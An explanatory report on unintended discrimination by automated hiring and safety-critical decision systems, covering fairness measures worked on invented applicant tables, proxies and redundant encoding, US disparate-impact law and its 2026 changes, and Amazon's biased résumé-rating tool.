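# Unintended discrimination by automated decision systems in hiring and safety-critical uses

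## What unintended discrimination is and how it is measured

Unintended discrimination happens when a decision process leaves one group worse off than another although nobody set out to harm that group. An automated system can discriminate even if it is group-blind, meaning it never receives the protected attribute (race, sex, age, disability or another trait on which the law restricts decisions) as an input. One health care algorithm that affected millions of people consistently underestimated the medical needs of Black patients. In *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI*, the US advocacy coalition Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights attributes this error to the fact that the algorithm measured need by past spending, although American health care had historically spent less on Black patients than on white patients.

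The debate over what counts as fair is older than machine learning. Researchers debated numerical definitions of fairness in the years after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, but had mostly stopped by the end of the 1970s without agreeing on a single definition. Research increased sharply after 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported racial differences in the errors of COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend.

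### The parts of an automated decision

Suppose an employer wants software to pick which applicants to interview. The inputs are the facts the software receives about each person, such as past job titles, years of experience and the words of a résumé. The label is the recorded outcome the model has to predict. For past applicants, it might be a manager's later rating or whether the company hired them. The employer wants to know who would do the job well, and neither label measures exactly that. The same kind of gap between the label and the purpose caused the fault in the health care case.

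During training, a program compares the model's predictions with the labels in thousands of past cases and adjusts the numbers inside the model to bring later predictions closer to the labels. The finished model turns a new applicant's inputs into a score, which users can often read as an estimated chance of the outcome. Someone then picks a threshold. For example, applicants who score 0.7 or more might get an interview, while the rest are rejected. Moving the threshold changes how many errors the system makes and who bears them. Some employers instead interview a fixed number of applicants, such as the top twenty, so the threshold depends on the scores of everyone who applied. Others give the score to a recruiter, who makes the decision.

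A gap between groups can enter at any of these points. An input can act as a proxy for a protected attribute, meaning that it carries information about that attribute. A ZIP code can be a proxy for race because American neighbourhoods remain segregated. Labels reflect the judgement of whoever made them. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights cites a study of hate speech data in which annotators disproportionately marked tweets in Black vernacular English as offensive or abusive, and models trained on their labels disproportionately flagged such posts. A model may also fit a group badly if the training cases include few of its members. The Leadership Conference suggests this may be why some facial recognition tools identified lighter-skinned men almost perfectly but repeatedly failed on darker-skinned women.

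Problems can also arise after training. A hiring tool built on one company's records may work poorly in another industry or region. When a system's decisions affect the data it uses next, an error can reinforce itself. For example, a crime forecast may send more police to a neighbourhood, where they make more arrests, and those arrests raise the next forecast regardless of the true crime rate.

These problems do not mean that human judgement is safer. The coalition itself accepts that a tool that measures skills accurately might be preferable to a person who may be swayed by stereotypes or favour people they know. Whether software has made discrimination worse depends on how large the gap between groups would have been if recruiters had decided without it, and testing the software alone cannot show that.

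### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law distinguishes two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, as when a recruiter discards applications from women or a scoring formula subtracts points for being over 50. It does not require ill will. An employer who keeps women off a dangerous job to protect them is still treating them differently because of their sex. Disparate impact means that a practice that looks neutral harms a group, and the employer either cannot justify the practice or could have avoided the harm. The law firm Parsons Behle & Latimer, in *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026), gives the example of requiring employees to be able to lift 100 pounds. This rule may exclude disproportionately many women, and it is unlawful unless business necessity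 justifies it. A furniture moving company might be able to justify it, but an accountancy firm would not. The European terms direct and indirect discrimination make roughly the same distinction.

A group-blind model does not receive the attribute, so a claim of disparate treatment against its user is hard to establish. Most of the legal argument about such models therefore concerns disparate impact, a doctrine that began with the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* and that Congress wrote into statute in 1991 (SHRM, *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*).

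Discrimination harms people even when nobody intends it, and an omission in a scoring formula can be enough to cause it. Mary Louis, a Black woman with a federal housing voucher and 16 years of perfect rent payments, applied to rent a home and was turned down by SafeRent Solutions' screening system. According to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the scoring did not properly account for vouchers, although housing authorities pay about 73% of a voucher holder's rent directly to the landlord. The system therefore treated voucher holders as having less money for rent than they had, and Black and Hispanic people hold a disproportionate share of vouchers. The case settled for almost $2.3 million.

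Developers can often reduce a gap of this kind without losing much accuracy, because they can usually build several models that predict about equally well but produce gaps of different sizes. Upstart, a lender that uses AI to decide on student loans, let an outside law firm monitor its model. The monitor found no proxies for race in the model, but it did find lower approval rates for Black applicants. It also identified less discriminatory alternatives, the legal term for practices that serve the same purpose about as well with a smaller gap between groups. Both sides recognized the gap, but they disagreed about how much accuracy a lender must give up to shrink it. Upstart declined to adopt the alternatives, saying they would predict default and early repayment less accurately. The monitor judged that loss "so small as to not be meaningful".

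On 9 June 2026, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised that the disparate impact provisions of federal employment law are unconstitutional as currently interpreted and applied, particularly by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces that law. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) that the opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still face liability.

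### The measures, worked on 400 applicants

Testing a system for disparate impact starts with counting. The table shows one round of selection among 400 invented applicants, 200 from each of two groups. Half of each group is qualified. In prediction terms, "selected" is a positive decision and "qualified" is a positive outcome.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 |
| Qualified applicants | 100 | 100 |
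| Selected | 100 | 60 |
| Selected and qualified | 80 | 50 |
| Selected but not qualified | 20 | 10 |
| Rejected although qualified | 20 | 50 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 30% |
| Impact ratio | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 50% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 10% |
| Precision | 80% | 83% |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For group B, this is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), US agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. To reach 0.8, the employer would have had to select 80 members of group B, 20 more than it did.

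The ratio does not reflect how many people applied. With 200 applicants in each group, the 20-point difference in selection rates is about four standard errors, which chance alone would rarely produce. With 20 in each group, ten selections against six give the same ratio of 0.6, but the difference is only 1.3 standard errors, which chance alone would produce fairly often. The rule is therefore useful for identifying cases to examine more closely.

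The official standing of the four-fifths rule has changed very recently. In May 2023 the EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) set out how existing law on adverse impact may apply to selection tools that use AI. On 8 December 2026 the commission rescinded its nearly 50-year-old guidelines on hiring and promotion, as WGAU's *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026) reported. According to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*, the 2–1 vote covered the four-fifths rule but left liability for disparate impact in place. Anyone with the counts can still compute an impact ratio, and employers still have reason to do so. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) had already warned that the June opinion did not mean employers could safely stop monitoring.

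A system satisfies equal selection rates, also called demographic parity, if it selects the same proportion of each group. The measure is easy to compute because it ignores who is qualified, but for the same reason an employer could satisfy it by choosing carefully from group A and picking the same proportion of group B at random.

Error rates depend on whether applicants are qualified as well as whether they are selected. The false negative rate is the share of qualified applicants whom the employer rejects, which is 20% in group A and 50% in group B. The true positive rate is the share of qualified applicants whom the employer selects, 80% in group A and 50% in group B. The false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants whom the employer selects, 20% in group A and 10% in group B. Members of group B are less likely to be selected whether or not they are qualified, as we would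 expect if they were held to a higher standard.

Equal error rates, also called equalized odds, requires the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate in every group. Hardt, Price and Srebro defined it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). With Ŷ for the decision, Y for the true outcome and G for the group, the condition is

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y,\ G=A) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y,\ G=B), \quad y \in \{0,1\}.$$

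The intuition behind one fairness criterion, loosely paraphrased from the survey *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022), is that once we know how a person would really turn out, learning the person's group should not change the prediction. A perfect predictor always passes, even if one group contains more qualified people than the other, but a model that works well only for the majority fails. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) gives an example of failure in which one group has a true positive rate of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 0.2, while both rates are 0.4 in the other group. In the second group, people with and without the outcome are equally likely to get a positive prediction, so the prediction carries no information about who has the outcome.

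Equalized odds has two common weaker versions. Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates, and predictive equality requires only equal false positive rates. The right choice depends on how a positive decision affects the person. In hiring, a false positive benefits the applicant. If the model predicts which employees to fire, a false positive means a good worker loses a job. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) concludes that equal opportunity is the wrong test for firing because it does not account for false positives. Risk scores require the same attention to what a positive decision does, since "positive" usually means "high risk".

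Precision is the share of selected people who are in fact qualified. It is 80 of 100 (80%) in group A and 50 of 60 (about 83%) in group B. By this measure the decisions look fair, or even slightly strict towards group B, since the people selected from that group are qualified slightly more often. An employer who reviews only the people it hired would therefore see nothing wrong.

Calibration by group extends the idea to scores. It requires a given score to mean the same chance of the outcome in every group, so that among people who score 0.7, equal shares of both groups turn out to be qualified. If we treat the decisions in the table as a score with two values, "selected" means nearly the same thing in both groups, because 80% of the people selected from group A and 83% of those selected from group B were qualified. Precision misses the unfairness among the people rejected, where 20 of the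 100 from group A were qualified (20%), compared with 50 of the 140 from group B (36%).

A short identity ties several of these numbers together. If b is a group's base rate, the share of the group that has the outcome, then

selection rate = b × (true positive rate) + (1 − b) × (false positive rate).

For group B, the selection rate is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3. Both groups here have a base rate of 0.5, so equal error rates would have produced equal selection rates. When base rates differ, equal error rates can produce unequal selection rates, which is one reason the measures conflict.

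Other definitions of fairness apply to individuals rather than group averages. Individual fairness requires that people who are alike in the ways relevant to the decision receive similar decisions. Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have received the same decision if they had belonged to another group and everything that follows from that membership had changed too.

The table shows which rejected applicants were qualified. An employer rarely knows this, because the people it turns away never do the job. It can calculate selection rates from its records of applications and decisions, but it often cannot calculate false negative rates, because they depend on how rejected applicants would have performed.

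Comparing groups also requires knowing who belongs to which. An auditor needs this information even when the model makes its decisions without it. Whether to collect such data is disputed. WGAU reported that at the same December meeting, the EEOC stopped requiring larger employers to file yearly figures on the race and sex of their workforce. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports encourage people to assume that any disparity results from discrimination, and that they push companies towards illegal quotas. Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against the change, said that erasing the data would make discrimination harder to prove, and pointed to a case in which the reports showed one woman among roughly 50 employees over four years. The reports count employees, not applicants, so they could never yield a selection rate, but they could show an investigator where to ask for one.

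### Safety-critical decisions

In this report, safety-critical uses are medical care, road safety, and decisions that officials justify by public safety, such as whether to hold a defendant before trial. A wrongly rejected job applicant loses an interview and perhaps a job, but can usually apply elsewhere. A patient whose pneumonia goes unnoticed or a pedestrian whom a car fails to detect may die, and a defendant wrongly scored as high-risk may spend months in jail.

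The two kinds of error also differ more in severity. Braking for a shadow jolts the passengers and may surprise the driver behind, while failing to brake for a person can kill them. Measures built for hiring can hide a difference between groups in the more serious error. If a detector finds 98% of pedestrians in one group and 90% in another, the ratio of the two rates is 0.92, well above four-fifths, yet the detector misses people in the second group five times as often. For such a system, the false negative rate is the number to compare. Equal selection rates would make little sense for an X-ray model when one group has more of a disease than another, since no patient benefits if the model reports it equally often in both.

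Decisions also differ in whether they allocate something scarce. An employer with 160 places cannot take more people from group B without taking fewer from group A. A car can brake for everyone, so better detection of one group need not harm another. Medicine involves both kinds of decision. Reading one patient's scan correctly takes nothing from the next patient, but giving one patient a place in a care programme with limited staff means another patient does not get it.

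## How a model can sort people by a group it never sees

An employer can delete group membership from its data and still get a model that selects one group four times as often as another. Two ordinary conditions are enough to produce this result. Past records understate one group's success, and one of the model's inputs is more common in the other group. An invented example shows how these conditions combine.

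### A hobby that predicts success

Suppose an employer trains a model on 2,000 past employees, 1,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B. Half of each group is qualified. The label is whether managers recorded the employee as successful, which they did for 90% of the qualified people in A, only 60% of the qualified people in B, and nobody unqualified. The model never receives the employee's group. Its only input is whether the employee has a particular hobby, which is unrelated to ability and shared by 80% of A and 20% of B.

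| | Group A | Group B | Both groups | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with the hobby | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | |
| Recorded successes among them | 360 | 60 | 420 | 0.42 |
| People without the hobby | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | |
| Recorded successes among them | 90 | 240 | 330 | 0.33 |

The model's arithmetic is correct. People with the hobby do have more recorded successes, because most of them belong to A, the group that managers rated generously. Within each group, the hobby makes no difference. With or without it, 45% of A and 30% of B have a recorded success.

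Now the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 0.4. Everyone with the hobby scores that high and nobody else does, so the employer selects 80% of A and 20% of B, an impact ratio of 0.25. The managers' own records differed by 15 percentage points and the average scores differ by about 5 (about 0.40 for A and 0.35 for B), but the selection rates differ by 60. The gap is this large because the threshold falls between the only two scores the model can give. At 0.3 the employer would interview everyone, and at 0.45 nobody. A real model gives many different scores, which usually softens the effect, but a threshold set where many people's scores are close together can still turn a slight difference in scores into a large difference in decisions.

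Comparing how new hires from each group perform would mislead this employer. Half of the people it selects from each group are qualified, the same share it would get by choosing at random. But if the same managers rate the new hires in the same way as before, 45% of those from A and 30% of those from B will count as successes. The employer could easily conclude that its model had been too lenient towards B.

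Neither condition is enough alone. If the managers had recorded success for 90% of qualified people in both groups, everyone would score 0.45, whatever their hobbies. If the hobby had been equally common in both groups, everyone would score 0.375. The effect doesn't require biased labels either. If the groups really differed in the outcome, the model would pick up that difference through the hobby in the same way. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. When an analysis leaves out a variable that matters, it attributes some of that variable's effect to other inputs that correlate with it. *A statistical framework for fair predictive algorithms* (2016) makes this point about group-blind models, and adds that in many of their uses the outcome is recorded with bias.

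### Why deleting the proxy is not enough

Deleting the hobby would solve the problem in this example only because the model has no other inputs left. A real hiring or lending model may have hundreds of inputs, and many of them will carry a little information about the group. Computer scientists call this redundant encoding. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a social media profile, where erasing the fields for a user's sex and the sex they are interested in "almost surely does not hide homosexuality", because months of online activity reveal it anyway. The paper classes redlining, the refusal of services to whole neighbourhoods, as a well-known form of redundant encoding.

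Deleting inputs removes information about the group slowly because many weak clues add up to a strong one. If there were 101 yes-or-no inputs, each true of 60% of group A and 40% of group B and otherwise unrelated to one another, a guess based on one input would be right 60% of the time. A guess based on the majority of 25 inputs would be right about 85% of the time, and one based on all 101 about 98%. Deleting ten of the 101 would lower that only to about 97%. Real inputs overlap, so each extra one adds less, but the pattern is the same. The model does not have to work out anyone's group as a separate step. Training gives each input a small weight because each slightly improves the prediction of the label, and the weighted sum of the inputs ends up tracking the group.

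Some inputs act as a proxy for a group only when combined. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, points out that the language a person speaks at home is a much better sign of being an immigrant when we also know which country the home is in. Someone reviewing the inputs one at a time could approve both and miss the proxy they form together.

A direct way to measure the problem is to train a second model to predict the group from all the other inputs together. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) did this in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*. They scored the second model by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 means the inputs reveal nothing about the group, and 1 means they reveal it completely. Data can reveal the group even where people wouldn't expect it to. For example, models can predict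 a patient's race from a chest X-ray.

Removing all the information that reveals people's group can make a model useless. *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (2021) found that deleting gendered words hid some of the information about applicants' gender before screening performance began to suffer, but the one experiment that hid gender completely left the screening model useless. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) cites an explanation by the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, who wrote that criteria relevant to a decision may "also happen to serve as reliable proxies for class membership". In their view, removing those criteria makes every decision less accurate.

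Lenders still review inputs one by one. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, describes institutions that sort variables into green, yellow and red lists using a mix of judgement and correlation, with no firm guidance from regulators on where to draw the lines. (Sharma works at Upstart, the lender that declined its monitor's less discriminatory alternatives.) Correlation can also miss a proxy that identifies only part of a group. If a line appears on the résumés of one woman in a hundred and no men, it correlates weakly with sex, but every applicant who has it is a woman, and a flexible model can learn to treat those women differently.

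Sharma's remedy is to look for the most revealing value of an input instead of its average association. The test flags the input if membership among people with that value reaches a threshold T, which depends on the group's share of the population π and on a chosen strength of evidence B:

$$T = \frac{B\pi}{1-\pi+B\pi}.$$

The ratio B is how many times as common the value is among members of the group as among non-members. In the hobby example, lacking the hobby is four times as common in group B as in group A, so the ratio is 4. With π = 0.5, this gives T = 0.8, which is the share of people without the hobby who belong to group B. Adjusting for π matters for small groups because a flat rule that flagged an input only when 95% of the people with some value belonged to the group would require a ratio of 19 for a group that makes up half the population, and about 614 for one that makes up 3%.

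Sharma also proposes adjusting a flagged input instead of deleting it. For example, the length of a credit history helps to predict repayment but can reveal age. Capping the length removes the part that identifies older people and keeps some of the information that helps to predict repayment. But this method adjusts one input at a time, so it doesn't address what many inputs can reveal together.

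### Keeping the group in training

The economists Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a method that seems backwards at first. Instead of hiding the group from the model, the developer includes it during training and then holds it constant when the model makes predictions. Written as an equation, the group-blind model from the hobby example is

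$$\text{score} = 0.33 + 0.09 \times \text{hobby},$$

where "hobby" is 1 for people who have it and 0 for everyone else. Add a second input that is 1 for members of A and 0 for members of B, train again, and the result is

$$\text{score} = 0.30 + 0 \times \text{hobby} + 0.15 \times \text{group}.$$

The hobby's weight falls to zero because the group variable now accounts for the whole difference for which the hobby had been a proxy. When scoring applicants, the developer enters the same value of "group" for everyone. If that value is the average, 0.5, everyone scores 0.375. Equal scores are correct here because the hobby is unrelated to ability. If the data also contained a useful input, such as a test of job skills, that input would keep the weight it has within each group. Pope and Sydnor illustrated the method on data from a US system for profiling unemployed workers, and reported that it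 can remove proxy effects while predicting better than a model that excludes the contentious variables.

*Eliminating Latent Discrimination* (Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi, 2018) developed the same idea for machine learning. It compares other models with a full model, which is the most accurate model that uses all the information, including the group. A model shows latent discrimination if, within either group, it reverses the full model's ranking of people or separates people whom the full model tied. The group-blind hobby model does this because it ranks the members of A who have the hobby above the 200 who don't, although the full model gives all of A the same score. The proxy is therefore unfair to some members of the favoured group too, and it helps the 200 members of B who have the hobby. On several real data sets, Ghili and colleagues found that their method improved fairness with very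 little loss of accuracy.

The method has also been tested on pretrial detention. In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie used New York City data to test two algorithms designed to eliminate proxy effects, and found that both substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained compared with commonly used algorithms. Using race in training to remove its influence is hard to reconcile with a legal tradition that favors ignoring race, and Yang and Dobbie argue that the doctrine needs rethinking.

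Biased labels limit what this method can achieve. In the hobby example, it corrected the ranking but left the scores too low. Everyone scores 0.375, although half of them are qualified, so an employer that kept its threshold at 0.4 would now reject all 2,000. Moving the threshold easily fixes this, and Ghili and colleagues build such a shift into their procedure.

Adding the group to the model does nothing to remove a second kind of label bias. Suppose that half the people in each group are qualified, that 10% of group A and 40% of group B have taken a two-year break from work, and that the break has no bearing on ability. Managers hold the break against people in either group, recording success for 90% of qualified people without one and 50% of qualified people with one. In both groups, the share with a recorded success is therefore 45% without a break and 25% with one. A group-blind model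 gives the break a weight of −0.20. Adding the group leaves that weight unchanged, because the managers' prejudice is against the break itself. A threshold of 0.4 selects 90% of A and 60% of B, an impact ratio of 0.67. The model would still be acceptable under Ghili and colleagues' definition, which takes the full model's ranking within each group as the true order of merit.

The method also gives up calibration by group, as they acknowledge. In the hobby example, everyone scores 0.375, but 45% of A and 30% of B have a recorded success. That loss is harmless when the records are wrong and the groups are equally able. If the records were right, people with the same score would have different chances of success depending on their group.

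### Three routes to a gap

The hobby example combines two causes of a gap, a proxy and a biased label. Amazon's résumé tool and the X-ray models show how much inputs can reveal about a person's group. The clearest case of a biased label is the hospital risk score, which used accurate records but predicted cost instead of illness.

The remaining route is that an input, or the training data as a whole, may work less well for one group, even without a proxy or a bad label. Suppose half of each group is qualified, the labels are accurate, and the only input is a skills test. In group A, 80% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified people pass. In group B, perhaps because the test's language is unfamiliar, the figures are 60% and 40%. The model scores everyone who passes at 0.7 and everyone else at 0.3, and the employer interviews those who pass. Half of each group gets an interview, so the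 impact ratio is 1.0, but the employer turns away 40% of B's qualified applicants and only 20% of A's. Adding the group to a simple additive model does not help, because the group gets a weight of zero and the scores stay the same. This problem is most dangerous in systems such as pedestrian detectors, when they miss some people more often than others.

Ceccon and colleagues tested which kinds of bias in training data lead to the most discrimination. They took seven data sets, covering subjects such as income, credit, reoffending and medical images, and altered the data used to build the models. In some runs they removed some or all members of the disadvantaged group. In others they changed a share of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. They also made proxies stronger by adding a noisy copy of the protected attribute, or weaker by deleting the inputs most closely related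 to it. They then measured the gaps between groups on unaltered test data. Removing people led to less discrimination than the field usually assumes, while proxies combined with biased labels were far more harmful.

This fits the hobby example, where the two conditions had no effect separately but a large one together. The experiment used the original labels as its standard, so it did not measure any bias already in them. Still, it gives reason for caution about the popular remedy of collecting more data on a neglected group, because more records from the same managers would teach the model those managers' habits more precisely.

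### When a relevant input is also a proxy

People mainly disagree about inputs that carry information about both the job and the group. Few would defend scoring applicants on an irrelevant hobby. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) gives the example of ZIP codes, which may stand in for race but arguably also carry legitimate information, in which case leaving them out of an analysis distorts it too. A good example in hiring is the career gap, which Swisher (2026), in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, lists among the features that hiring tools use. If group B in the example of the two-year break is women, who took most of their breaks to raise children, people could disagree about whether the break is a proxy for sex.

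Tschantz surveyed the competing definitions and separates several questions that people conflate when they call an input a "proxy": how well the input predicts the group, whether the model uses it, whether decisions differ by group, whether using the input causes that difference, and whether the model would have used the input if it had been given the group directly. Tschantz finds no combination of answers that everyone would accept as the definition, and treats being a proxy as a matter of degree.

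The simplest statistical definition of a proxy is any input that correlates with the group. The career gap fits this definition, but so does almost everything else about a person. Tschantz gives the counterexample of a test for the gene variant that causes sickle cell anaemia. The result correlates with race, but it would be odd to call it a proxy for race when a doctor uses it to predict the disease.

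Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, offer a narrower test: an input is a proxy if it is useful because of its link to the group. In one of their examples, a life insurer that may not use genetic information learns that an applicant belongs to a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. If membership stops predicting claims once the insurer's model includes the genetic risk itself, membership was a proxy. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, constructs a similar example from lending. A change of surname and the number of joint bank accounts predict default, but their predictive power drops to zero once the bank adds marital status to the model.

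The hobby fails this test. The career gap passes because its weight stays at −0.20 after the group is added, so it does not count as a proxy. But the weight would also be −0.20 if the breaks had really weakened people's skills and the managers had recorded this accurately. The test cannot distinguish these two situations, because both produce the same data. Its results can also be unstable when two inputs carry the same information. Tschantz notes that some common training methods split the weight evenly between two such inputs, while others may give all of it to one almost arbitrarily. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, adds that the test misses algorithmic redlining, because ZIP codes predict repayment partly through wealth and income and would keep much of their predictive power even after the lender accounted for race.

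Causal definitions ask what would happen if someone could change the input. For Kilbertus and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, a proxy P is something the protected attribute influences and that we choose to label as a proxy. A model with prediction Ŷ discriminates through it if, for some values p and p′,

$$\Pr(\hat{Y} \mid do(P=p)) \neq \Pr(\hat{Y} \mid do(P=p')).$$

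The "do" means that we set the input to p by hand and let everything that depends on it adjust. The career gap clearly counts under this definition, provided we choose to label it a proxy, because being a woman makes a break more likely and giving the same applicant an unbroken history would raise her score. The remedy is to cancel the gap's total influence. If a break also lowers an applicant's years of experience, which lowers her score again, the developer has to give the break enough positive weight to make up for both effects. An employer who thinks experience matters would object that this throws away real information. The definition also leaves the decisive choice of what to label a proxy to the person applying it, and it misses some familiar cases. For example, an employer that wanted workers with low health costs might require all of them to gather shopping carts. Tschantz observes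 that being willing to gather carts does not result from having low health costs, since good health produces both.

Other accounts define a proxy by its history. Hellman once proposed, and then criticised, the view that an input is a proxy when past discrimination or injustice explains its correlation with the group. The philosopher Gabrielle Johnson holds a related view that does not require a current correlation. The career gap would probably count as a proxy if women took breaks because employers had pushed mothers out of work, but it would be harder to classify if they took them freely. Membership of the Facebook group would not count, because people with an inherited illness would seek each other's company even in a perfectly just society.

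Under US constitutional law, discrimination requires intent. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that gave veterans preference for state jobs when almost 98% of veterans were men. It held that the law was not sex discrimination unless the legislature had acted "because of" the harm to women, not merely "in spite of" it. By that standard, a career gap is a proxy only if somebody chose it in order to keep women out, so a model that found the pattern by itself would almost never be considered discriminatory.

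Hellman (2025) explains why none of these definitions is the single correct one. Each describes a relationship that people call a proxy, so the meaning of the word can't tell us which to use. The practical question is whether an employer that rejects a woman for a career gap should have to justify itself as if it had rejected her for being a woman. The answer depends on what discrimination is and why the law protects some traits and not others. Software hardly ever discriminates by proxy if discrimination means acting for a certain reason, but it often can if the protected trait only has to be among the causes of the treatment. Hellman thinks that treating people differently because of race or sex tends to demean them, so an input is a proxy when using it sends a similar message. Marking down graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, meets this definition, but an admissions preference for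 students whose parents did not finish college does not, even when the college adopts it to raise racial diversity. On this reasoning, a gap that an applicant's résumé labels "raising children" looks close to the Wellesley case, and an unexplained gap much less so. That answer seems sensible, but people will judge social meaning differently, and a developer could not easily turn that judgement into a test.

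Some legal scholars would rather regulate the results. Swisher proposes a ceiling on mutual information, a measure of how much the model's decision reveals about a person's group. For two groups of equal size and a yes-or-no decision, it runs from 0 bits, when the decision reveals nothing, to 1 bit, when it reveals the group completely. In Swisher's example, the model recommends 400 of 500 white applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants. These are the same rates as in the hobby example, and they give about 0.278 bits. A ceiling of 0.1 bits, which Swisher offers as an illustration, would make that model presumptively discriminatory without anyone having to identify the input responsible. The career-gap model, with selection rates of 90% and 60%, would fall just under that ceiling at about 0.09 bits, although its impact ratio of 0.67 is well below four-fifths. For a simple decision like this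 one, mutual information uses the same counts as the impact ratio, so it measures how far the outcomes differ but not whether the employer had a good reason for the difference.

Fagan's proposal does address the reasons for using a proxy, by comparing models. If two models predict equally well, the employer should use the one that relies less on proxies, and lawmakers could gradually set caps for cases in which removing proxies slightly reduces accuracy. An employer could keep using the career gap only if alternatives, such as a direct test of current skills, did not predict as well. Fagan would leave plaintiffs to find the better model, provided they get access to the data for testing. Prince and Schwarcz suggest stronger measures. Firms might have to collect and disclose data on protected groups, or use models that isolate the predictive power of the inputs nobody objects to, an approach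 close to Pope and Sydnor's method.

*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* is sceptical of both approaches. Removing race from the inputs assumes that race can be separated from its proxies, although American courts once used ancestry, religion and birthplace to decide what race a person was. Judging the outputs still requires someone to decide how large a difference is acceptable. The article argues that these are political choices, which programmers now make by intuition and with little legal supervision.

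Employers usually defend a disputed input, such as a career gap, by arguing that it predicts performance and that using it is therefore a business necessity, whoever it excludes. Barocas and Selbst thought that most models built on job-related traits would survive a legal challenge on this ground, and Tschantz reports that Prince and Schwarcz agree. Pauline Kim, another legal scholar, replied that the defence is close to circular, because developers select inputs for their correlation with some measure of the job. James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich would require an employer to show that its model's scores both correlate with job performance and explain it. Larry Alexander and Kevin Cole hesitate to condemn an accurate proxy while nobody knows it is a proxy, because its use neither results from prejudice nor spreads it.

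The invented examples support the critics, at least where the label is a human judgement. The hobby and the career gap both predicted the managers' ratings, but neither had anything to do with ability. The value of predictive validity depends on how well the predicted outcome measures ability. An employer should therefore test the career gap against something the same managers did not supply, such as output or error counts, before treating it as evidence of how well a person will work.

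## Software that reads résumés, from Amazon's tool to language models

Amazon began building software to rate job applicants in 2014 and had disbanded the team by early 2017. The project became public only in October 2018, when Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters described it in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), based on the accounts of five people familiar with the work.

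### Amazon's recruiting tool

The Edinburgh team grew to about a dozen people and created 500 models, each for a specific job function and location. They trained the models on résumés Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men. Each model learned to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés, and the tool rated new candidates from one to five stars.

The models gave little weight to skills that were common among IT applicants, such as the ability to write code in various languages, because skills that many applicants share do little to distinguish between them. They favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". They marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges.

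By 2015 Amazon had realised that its ratings of candidates for software developer and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. It edited the models to treat terms such as "women's" neutrally, but this did not rule out discrimination through other terms. With 50,000 terms, that was a reasonable concern, because several could carry the same information about gender, which is known as redundant encoding. Few reviewers would think to flag a word like "executed", even if they easily spotted "women's".

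Amazon gave up on the tool partly because it was biased and partly because it was bad at picking candidates. The models often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and their results were close to random.

The public evidence about the tool is thin. All of Dastin's sources were anonymous, and the article contains no selection rates, error rates or count of people affected. It also doesn't state which outcome the models learned to predict. The fault may have been in the label, for example if the models predicted whom Amazon had hired before, or in having too few women's résumés to learn from. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. The case is good evidence that a model can pick up gendered words from old résumés, but it doesn't show how much those words affected anyone's chances.

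### Paired résumés and human recruiters

A paired-résumé test can measure that difference. The researcher writes applications that are identical except for a signal of group membership, usually the name, then submits them and compares the decisions. Because the qualifications are the same, they can't explain a consistent difference in the decisions.

Economists first used the method on people. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent fictitious résumés to employers advertising jobs in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) puts the gap at about 3.2 percentage points, above a base of 6.5% for Black names. That is an impact ratio of about 0.67, well below the four-fifths threshold.

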